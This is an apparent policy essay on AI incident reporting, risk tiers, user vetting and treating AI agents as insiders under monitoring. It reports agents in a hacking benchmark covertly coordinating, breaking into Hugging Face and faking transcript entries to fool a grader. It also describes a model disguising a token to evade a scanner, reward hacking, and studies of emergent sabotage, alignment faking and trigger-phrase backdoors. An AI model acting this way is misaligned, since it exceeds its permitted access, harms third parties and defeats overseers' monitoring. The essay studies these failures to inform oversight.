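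OpenAI has reported at least one incident that was less clearly serious than a break-in. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with messages. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a deadline. OpenAI had declined to answer when two members of the US Congress asked whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face break-in.

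Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, the intrusion would probably go on the slowest track because it involves another company. The victim may also have duties. For example, if the files contained personal data about people in the EU, data protection law could require the victim to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The victim can only do that if it notices the intrusion or the AI company tells it.

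In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI supports a legal duty to notify affected organizations promptly in writing when a model gets past their security during development or testing and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This duty would cover the example without requiring proof of a catastrophe. If the agent had opened only a few files, however, it could still be disputed whether the access was material.

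The legal position would change if the agent in the example had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result. The developer would then have 15 days to report in California. In the EU it would have ten days to report the death, or two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The agent's behavior could be the same as in the original example, with only the target and luck making the difference.

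A company with no duty to report an incident can still be sued under other laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security, and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about the safety of its products (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A lawsuit can punish poor precautions, but it comes months too late to help contain an attack.

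### Deciding which incidents need an international response

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure that would catch more of these cases. It sorts incidents into three categories: escalate if countries need to coordinate a response, alert if they should share information or offer help, and discard if no international response is needed.

The procedure first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is within its scope. It escalates a case immediately, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control of the model. It assesses other cases together with any earlier incidents that had the same root cause. The next criteria are how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it is irreversible. Finally,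 the procedure checks for near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

The immediate triggers follow the World Health Organization's rules on infectious disease, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. An agent that broke into another company could meet the trigger for loss of control before anyone knew how much damage it had done.

The researchers tried the procedure on ten documented incidents. It escalated five, including a state-sponsored cyberattack and a group of influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence. It issued alerts for an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and for misaligned behavior by an autonomous agent. It discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

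The test can find gaps, but it doesn't show how accurate the procedure would be in practice. The researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria, and ten cases are too few to estimate a miss rate. The alert for the misaligned agent also suggests that people could disagree about what counts as losing control.

Small harms were also difficult to add up. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent. One image might score only 2 or 3 on the procedure's five-point severity scale, below the 4 needed for escalation. The researchers could escalate the case by treating the images as one incident. Even then, it did not reach 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result depended on a judgment about how to combine different harms.

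SB 53 has the same problem, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's rules for financial companies, which combine computer failures that share a root cause. Those rules also set much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses.

Some harms don't begin or end clearly enough to count as incidents. By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause their problems, and a regulator that treated the total as an incident would be responding to an emergency all the time. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal range and escalating when the rate changes abnormally. If the share rose to 0.10%, for example, more than 200,000 additional people would show these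 signs, and the regulator would have reason to investigate.

### Shared tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by how much harm they are likely to cause. The proposal came from a meeting of experts organized by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each tier would cover a range of probabilities and severities of harm and specify the safeguards a system needs. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If safeguards could not bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the company should not deploy it.

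Most companies base their tiers on tests of what a model can do. Caputo and colleagues consider such tests easier to run but incomplete. A test gives only a lower limit on a model's abilities and does not show who will use the model, what they already know or how well society can defend itself. A model that helps people write malware is more dangerous if many criminals can use it and their targets have weak security. Companies may need governments to supply some of this information.

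Shared tiers would also help regulators add up risks across companies. Suppose ten companies each accept a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. Each company might consider its own risk acceptable even if the public would reject the total.

The proposal would work best for hacking, where small attacks are common enough to provide data and will probably come before large ones. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so widely that any estimate would be very uncertain. Caputo and colleagues recommend written scenarios for such risks, and tests of ability where even scenarios are impractical. This is a sensible fallback, but the shared numbers would be least available for some of the gravest harms.

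### Choosing a trigger

The amount of computing is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a developer can calculate it before a model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about two years. The newer model would have the same abilities but fall well below California's threshold. Lowering the threshold regularly would help, but it would also bring in more models that are no longer unusual.

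Revenue is also easy to check, but it measures whether a company can pay for safeguards, not how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a very capable model and avoid SB 53's heavier duties.

There is still a good case for sparing smaller developers. A $5 million compliance program would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, and 25% at one that earns $20 million. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warns in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that stricter rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from new competitors, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI wants California to require monitoring during development. It already does this monitoring, at what it calls "great cost", so the requirement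 would impose new costs mainly on its rivals.

OpenAI proposes limiting federal safety rules to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models. This would exempt nearly all startups, but if a small company did build a model that could attack hospitals, the attacks would be just as harmful. The exemption is easier to defend for costly duties such as audits and round-the-clock monitoring than for incident reports, which cost little unless something has gone wrong. SB 53 already makes this distinction by requiring even developers below its revenue threshold to report critical incidents.

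A model's demonstrated ability is closer to what regulators care about than training compute, revenue or use. But someone has to test the model first, and a company that does poor testing could escape scrutiny. The EU's approach to powerful models deals with this fairly well. Developers must notify regulators if they train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and regulators can then use evidence about that model to move it into or out of the strictest class. This approach depends on regulators having enough expertise to challenge a company's evidence.

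Incident reports could help them build that expertise, but only if the reports cover more than disasters. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and treats how the state sorts those reports as an important early choice. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more trivial cases, so the state would need its own way to pick out the few that are urgent. It could accept short reports of near misses and fully investigate only those that reveal a new ability or a failed safeguard.

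## Do security clearances offer a workable model?

Governments had to decide how closely to watch trusted insiders long before companies had AI agents. The US government checks almost everyone who works for it, but it examines a clerk far less thoroughly than someone who handles nuclear secrets. An AI company could take the same approach to people who want to use its models for dangerous work, or to the models themselves.

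### How the US government vets people

According to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, an official fact sheet, vetting starts with an agency considering how much damage someone could do by abusing a position. The agency rates the possible harm to public trust as low, moderate or high risk. If the job could affect national security, the agency also rates its sensitivity. *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, a regulation reproduced in eCFR, sets three levels. Someone in a noncritical-sensitive job could cause significant or serious damage, someone in a critical-sensitive job exceptionally grave damage, and someone in a special-sensitive job inestimable damage.

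A job can be critical-sensitive even if it involves no secrets, for example if its holder could exploit critical infrastructure and "act independently without detection". A job auditing critical-sensitive work can also be critical-sensitive, because an auditor's neglect could do just as much damage.

These ratings determine how thorough the person's background investigation is. The government is gradually reducing its five investigation tiers to three. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's investigations, and the table gives its prices for agencies outside the Defense Department from October 2026 (DCSA, 2025).

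| Position | Old tier | New tier | Initial investigation (old tiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, not sensitive | 1 | Low | $197 |
| Moderate risk, not sensitive | 2 | Moderate | $455 |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk (Secret clearance) | 3 | Moderate | $455 |
| High risk, not sensitive | 4 | High | $4,460 |
| Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive (Top Secret clearance) | 5 | High | $5,890 |

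Investigators check a person's history and may interview people who know them well. An adjudicator who took no part in the investigation then decides. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives average investigation times of 57 days for moderate-risk jobs and 82 days for high-risk ones between April and June 2026. These figures may not be exact. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports significant problems with the reliability of clearance data.

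About 80% of people start work before the process ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. These workers start after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and quick record checks.

Passing an investigation makes a person eligible to see classified information, but an agency grants access only to the information the person needs for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. If the rule works, a spy with a Top Secret clearance can take only the secrets that their job requires, even if investigators missed every warning sign.

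Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals. According to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, the interval was ten years for a Secret clearance and five for Top Secret. Someone who got into serious trouble a year after a Top Secret investigation might go unexamined for another four years. Continuous vetting uses automated record checks that alert security staff when something new appears. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

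Continuous vetting is also much cheaper than reinvestigation for Top Secret jobs. Five years of it costs $417 at DCSA's rate of $83.40 a year, while one reinvestigation costs $3,230. For Secret jobs it costs more, at $834 for ten years compared with $410 for a reinvestigation.

The alerts also create work. In a single quarter of 2026, DCSA's pending follow-up cases from continuous vetting rose from about 9,000 to 27,000, which added to its backlog of investigations. A spy who has no arrests, suspicious debts or other telltale records may never set off an alert.

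### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some intelligence and law enforcement jobs also require a polygraph test. The polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for changes associated with lying. The US Department of Energy began screening employees this way in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department also commissioned a scientific review of the method.

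The National Research Council's review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. It thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate. The results depend on how strong a reaction counts as failing.

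| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Share of those passing who are spies | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,250 |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, about 200 loyal employees fail the test for every spy it catches. With the stricter standard for failure, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency would be right 99.9% of the time if it declared everyone loyal without testing anybody. Passing would also be very weak evidence of loyalty, because about one in 1,250 people who passed would be a spy, compared with one in 1,000 before the test.

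An agency could investigate everyone who failed the polygraph. At DCSA's price for a Top Secret investigation, investigating all 1,606 people would cost about $9.5 million, or $1.2 million for each of the eight spies. That might be worth paying to protect nuclear secrets if the investigations identified the spies. But the council noted that while doctors can often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, no such test existed to follow the polygraph.

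The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It advised agencies that still used them to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for action against an employee. It accepted that polygraphs might deter spies and prompt confessions, because these effects depend on people believing that the test works. But it warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. It also worried that spies might learn to manipulate their reactions, since those who posed the most serious threat would have the strongest incentive to do so.

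According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, in 2006 the department stopped polygraph screening of employees without a specific cause, such as signs of a secret relationship with a foreign power, but kept some random tests. The number of employees covered fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. The new policy also barred officials from denying access solely because of a test result.

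Intelligence agencies continued to use polygraphs for screening. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cited 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80% and 98%. Most of the projects dealt with specific events such as crimes, but the association saw no reason to expect much lower accuracy in screening. Even a test that caught 98% of spies and cleared 98% of loyal employees would accuse about 200 loyal people in the council's example, along with nearly all of the 10 spies.

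### Vetting users who do security work

AI companies already vet some of their users. To reduce false refusals of security work, Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for professionals who verify their identity and describe what they do.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
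|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

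Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organization must also confirm that it has controls such as background checks and company-managed devices, and supply evidence of its expertise. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

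Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and by default people may review automated flags. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. Work for clients needs a separate approval.

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals of defensive work on some models. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and access to specialized cyber models, but only approved organizations can join. An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI does not exempt participants from data retention by default.

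Both programs separate eligibility from access, as the government does with classified information. An organization approved by OpenAI must still turn Daybreak on for particular users or projects. Anthropic advises organizations to give each team only the tier it needs. Someone who steals an employee's account then gets the restricted abilities only if that employee had them.

Vetting works partly by lowering the base rate of malicious requests. Suppose one request for an exploit in 1,000 is malicious among the general public, but only one in 100,000 among verified professionals. If a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, about 8.7% of the public's flagged requests would be malicious, compared with about 0.1% of the professionals'. If a wrongful refusal costs $200 and a malicious request would cause $100,000 of damage, refusing is worthwhile when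 the probability of malice is above about 0.2%. The company should then refuse the public's flagged requests but answer the professionals' and review them later.

### Objections to verification

Legitimate users can find the process unreasonable. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one, but the safeguards interrupted the work. The engineer objected to waiting several days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, confirmed the problem and helped fix it. The engineer argued that criminals can use such models without applying to anyone.

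The wait for a response has become shorter. In early October, Anthropic's program page said it aimed to respond within seven business days, and by December the target for Defense Access was two days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the program. One fast approval is little evidence of the usual wait, though. Even two days is too long for a company under attack, so security teams need to apply before an emergency.

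Anthropic says it needs the data to monitor for misuse and find bad actors, much as it does with Fable 5. The engineer's complaint was too broad, since organizations with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. But most individuals still have to choose between privacy and access.

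Identity documents are harder to do without. If a company accepted unsupported claims, attackers could join as easily as defenders. Checking documents also makes it harder for banned users to return under a false name. However, a leak of those documents would harm honest applicants.

Small testing firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a recognized accreditation. They need a registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference, so a new firm or a tester who works alone would not qualify. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the program. The fund may help many small software projects, but it does little for a small testing firm that cannot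 use the same tools as its larger competitors.

The engineer's point about criminals is strongest for work that unrestricted models already do well. Verification is more useful for abilities that only the best restricted models have, so companies should loosen the requirements as openly available models catch up.

### Treating AI systems as insiders

An AI agent working inside a company can read confidential files and change important systems, much as an employee can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed rules for the powerful systems that AI companies use internally. They worried that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model to automate its research, and that the model could then gain resources and influence without anyone noticing.

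Under the proposal, a company would test a model for scheming before using it internally. It would then set tiers of access based on what people need for their work and, potentially, their security clearance. A board and a dedicated team would supervise internal use through technical monitoring and human review.

These tiers mainly limit which people can use a powerful AI system. A company can also limit what the system itself can access, and each part of personnel vetting has a rough equivalent for AI.

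The company would first rate the job. An agent that edits safety tests needs far more scrutiny than one that formats documents, even if both run on the same model. As with government auditors, an AI monitor that checks critical work should be in the same tier as that work, because a faulty monitor could let serious sabotage through.

A background check on a model would cover how it was trained, how it behaved in tests and what earlier versions did. In some ways this could reveal more than an investigation of a person. Developers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and examine its activations, while an investigator has to rely on records and interviews.

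Probation for a new model would resemble the preliminary clearance decisions that let people start work early. The model could begin with reversible tasks in a sandbox, where monitors check every action, and receive wider access as evidence accumulates. Starting early is safe only if access is limited, so a probation period with full access from the first day would give the company little protection.

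Least privilege, the closest equivalent to need-to-know, means giving an agent only the access its current task requires and removing that access afterward. The agent should not choose its own permissions, which Claude tried to do in the billing-records incident at Anthropic.

A company can revoke a model's access much faster than a person's, since a system like OpenAI's Control Room can cut the model off within 35 seconds. But the company must also cancel any passwords the agent obtained and stop any programs it left running, because these can keep working without the model.

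### Where the comparison fails

Employees differ, but copies of a model share weights. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. The employer should expect about one disloyal employee, and five or more would be very unlikely. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous flaw, 1,000 copies will probably all be free of it, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they all have it.

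Copies of a model share its flaws, which weakens the common rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, two independent employees would both be disloyal about once in a million cases, while two copies of the model would both have the flaw once in 1,000. The copies might not act on it at the same moment, especially if they see different information, but a company should not count the second copy as an independent check. Shared flaws do help investigators in one way, because finding a flaw in one copy is a reason to restrict all of them, while catching one spy reveals little about the spy's colleagues.

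A new version of an AI model has no track record. When a vetted government employee moves to another agency, the new agency can often accept the earlier clearance because it concerns the same person. A new model may have different abilities and motives from its predecessor, even if it keeps the name. If a company replaces its model every six months, a three-month probation would take up half of each model's time in use. Many copies working at once can build up a record quickly, but a million routine tasks may include none in which sabotage would be worthwhile.

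Sanctions may not deter a model either. An employee who steals secrets risks going to prison and losing their career and reputation. It is unclear whether any equivalent punishment would influence a model, and a model that acts to avoid retraining might respond by hiding its behavior better. The National Research Council thought that much of the polygraph's usefulness came from deterrence and confessions. If a similar test for AI had no deterrent effect, its value would depend almost entirely on its accuracy.

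A test for dangerous models could become less accurate if models recognize it. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models when they behave naturally, but half of them recognize the test and behave well. The detection rate falls to 40%. More capable models may be better at recognizing tests, so the test could be least reliable for the models that could do the most harm. The polygraph has a similar weakness, since trained spies may know how to control their reactions. Companies can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real tasks, but they cannot be sure that a model has not noticed.

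For these reasons, a one-time decision that a model is trustworthy should carry less weight than a person's clearance. Limits on access are more reliable because they reduce the damage whether or not the company has judged the model correctly. An agent without a password to the production database cannot delete it unless it finds another way in. Some agents look for one, as the speedrun incident showed, so the company has to test the limits as well as the model.

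Continuous review is useful for a similar reason: it can catch a model that passed every test but misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw. It can also examine an AI's work directly, while continuous vetting of people relies largely on outside records such as arrests. But the company needs enough staff to follow up on what the review finds. DCSA's follow-up cases tripled in one quarter when it was vetting only people, and a company's caseload could grow faster because it can add thousands of agents in a day.

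## Can anyone tell in advance which misbehavior is serious?

Every tiered scheme gives the least scrutiny to activity that someone has judged minor. If that judgment is wrong, a serious problem gets the least scrutiny, which also makes the mistake hard to discover. Suppose investigators read every transcript in a company's top tier but only one in 100 in its bottom tier. A serious problem placed in the bottom tier will occur about 100 times, on average, for each time an investigator reads about it.

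The judgment can go wrong in four ways:

- the company puts a dangerous job in a low tier
- a grave act looks like routine work
- many small acts add up to serious harm
- a minor fault is a symptom of a deeper problem in the model

### A dangerous job in a low tier

The Hugging Face break-in began in work that OpenAI did not think it needed to monitor closely. In July 2026 the company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and it relied on sandboxes to contain the models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

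OpenAI's monitors already covered many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but the company says they did not run on these tests. This test combined a very persistent model, reduced safeguards and instructions to break into things, but it probably seemed less urgent to monitor than a coding agent working on the company's real software because it ran in a sandbox. OpenAI later found that models could become over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software of its public products.

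OpenAI meant to keep the agents in these tests isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway by leaving messages in a shared service that supplied software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, although many recognized that it was outside their task.

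The agents' apparent motive was trivial. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They worked out the expected answers within hours, but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how answers were found, so the agents broke into another company for information they did not need. Someone listing the test's dangers beforehand probably would not have thought of this one.

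METR's numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem well before the break-in. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new message board the next day and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July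 11.

Responders can easily dismiss an alert about network scanning when it comes from a hacking test, because they expect that kind of activity there. Putting a job in the wrong tier can therefore lead people to rate everything that happens in it as less serious. The people leading the response in early July also didn't know how significant the message board was, so they treated the crash as a security fault in one service and missed what it revealed about the agents.

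OpenAI had at least one clue that might have helped it classify the work better beforehand. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. A company could therefore assign tiers by asking whether an agent has a legitimate way to finish its job and how long it may keep trying. But OpenAI established the connection only after the incident, and the next incident may depend on something else.

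OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved that monitoring with hindsight, a problem shared by other replays of this incident. Better evidence comes from a reviewing model from its coding product, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The company probably had adequate monitors for this misbehavior but had not applied them to the work where it occurred.

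### A grave act that looks routine

A monitor watching the right work must also be able to recognize a serious act. A model sabotaging a safety test might change the same few lines as a developer fixing a mistake.

OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem with the long-running model from the speedrun incident. The company paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can suspend it until the user has looked at it. In the replay of the model's past misbehavior, OpenAI judged everything the new safeguards missed to be low-severity.

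One of the misses was the failed attempt to enter other employees' machines. An agent might run the same commands whether it was looking for a lost file or for something to steal, and in either case it would do no harm if it failed, so the label is little evidence of what the model would have done if it had got in. Zvi Mowshowitz also doubted the label, and pointed out that in another case, where the model tried to kill every process it could reach, a timeout had limited the damage.

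The replay was a limited test. OpenAI says a model does not always repeat its misbehavior in a replay, because its output is partly random and the company could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. The replay also covered only a small set of situations, so there may be serious acts that the safeguards would have missed but that the model happened not to attempt this time.

Agents can also disguise an act on purpose. During the Hugging Face incident, some developed a way to show one command in their transcript while running another. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The fakes it noticed were all small tests, but it could not rule out better ones that it had missed. The agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automated grader, never people.

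OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. But METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, but neither account establishes whether they do. A monitor that reads transcripts needs a separate record of which commands ran, kept where the agent cannot change it.

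### Catching the act and leaving the cause

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and for describing its failures candidly. He mainly objected that the company had improved its ability to catch the model without removing the model's tendency to break rules to finish a task. He argued that a person who kept trying to get around an employer's security would lose their job, but OpenAI gave the model its access back.

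OpenAI also changed the model. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Mowshowitz accepted that this might help but doubted that forgetting was the central problem. The model once disguised an authentication token and told the user it was doing so to get past a scanner. This supports his doubt, because the model had not forgotten the scanner.

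His concern is mostly about later models. So far, models that escape a sandbox have usually revealed it themselves, for example by publishing their results. A model that planned further ahead might keep quiet. If a company responds to each incident only by blocking the route the model used, a more capable model could find routes that nobody has thought to monitor. The company would then have lost the chance to correct the underlying tendency while it was still easy to see.

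OpenAI argues that developers discover such tendencies through limited deployment. Its existing tests had missed the long-running model's misbehavior, and it doubts that any fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore lets a small number of people use the model under monitoring, pauses access when something goes wrong, and turns the failures into new tests. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. It had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

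This is a good argument for watching models in real use, since OpenAI would not otherwise have known what to fix. The clean record is weaker evidence, because it depends on the monitor detecting circumvention and on the company correctly judging which cases are serious. Limited deployment also gives a company information only about the settings it monitors. OpenAI published its account on July 20, and the next day it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened in tests outside that monitoring.

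Mowshowitz wanted evidence that the model now rarely attempted misaligned actions. A count of blocked attempts cannot provide this, because the count also depends on how good the monitor is. OpenAI later tested Astra and Sol with planted targets, which came closer because the test counted attempts whether or not they succeeded.

### Small acts that add up

The disguised token was part of a larger effort by the long-running model to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation. The model had noticed that those systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps could each look acceptable and still produce something nobody would have approved.

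That sequence occurred in a single session, so a monitor that read the whole session could have caught it. Other sequences spread across many sessions. The first message on OpenAI's package service, on May 12, was one agent's request for a missing file. Anyone who read only that agent's transcript could reasonably have called the request a nuisance. A monitor would have had to compare how different agents used the service to see that a network of agents was growing.

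People who misuse AI can divide their work in the same way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Thieves who steal a company's access key for an AI service are also hard to detect from single requests, because each request can look ordinary (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

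Weak evidence can become strong when a monitor combines it. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to only about one in 500,000. Twenty of them from one account, if independent, would multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and raise the chance to about 50%. In practice the requests would not be independent. A security consultant might make all 20 for one legitimate job, so the real probability would be much lower.

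A monitor can combine requests only if someone has kept them. Anthropic began storing data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for this reason, but banks, law firms and other regulated customers objected. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's compromise, in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitors analyze a rolling window of these records for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also look for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

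Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. When the monitors find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a notice that contains none of the conversation. (These differ from the safety cases that developers write to justify a model's release.) The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, whose staff cannot read them.

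This arrangement suits a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows which of its employees should be using the key. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer would then be investigating itself and Anthropic could not read the transcripts to check the customer's answer. An attacker could also spread requests over a longer period than the monitors examine. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of that period or the share of attacks the monitors detect, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the system improves on checking each request separately.

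### A small fault with a deeper cause

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward in training without doing the task as its designers intended. It usually does little direct damage, so a scale based on damage would class it as a nuisance. But it may teach the model habits that matter in other situations.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the training records of the research model that led the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test setup, copied the hidden original and received a high reward, so training reinforced what it had done. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine to change the time.

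OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but that total hid a sharp increase in serious forms, such as passing data to other agents.

OpenAI thinks rewarding this behavior may have contributed to the break-in. The records cannot prove this, because the model was also becoming more capable during training, which could explain both the increase in probing and the later attack. Experiments provide better evidence that training a model on a narrow fault can cause broader ones.

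In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

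The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which users asked for the flaws for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned in the same way, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered too. In another version, the model wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Its misaligned answers appeared almost only with that phrase, so a company that tested the model without it would have found very little wrong.

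Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (November 2025) describes a more realistic fault. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests by training it on documents they had written, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that made every test appear to pass.

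As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

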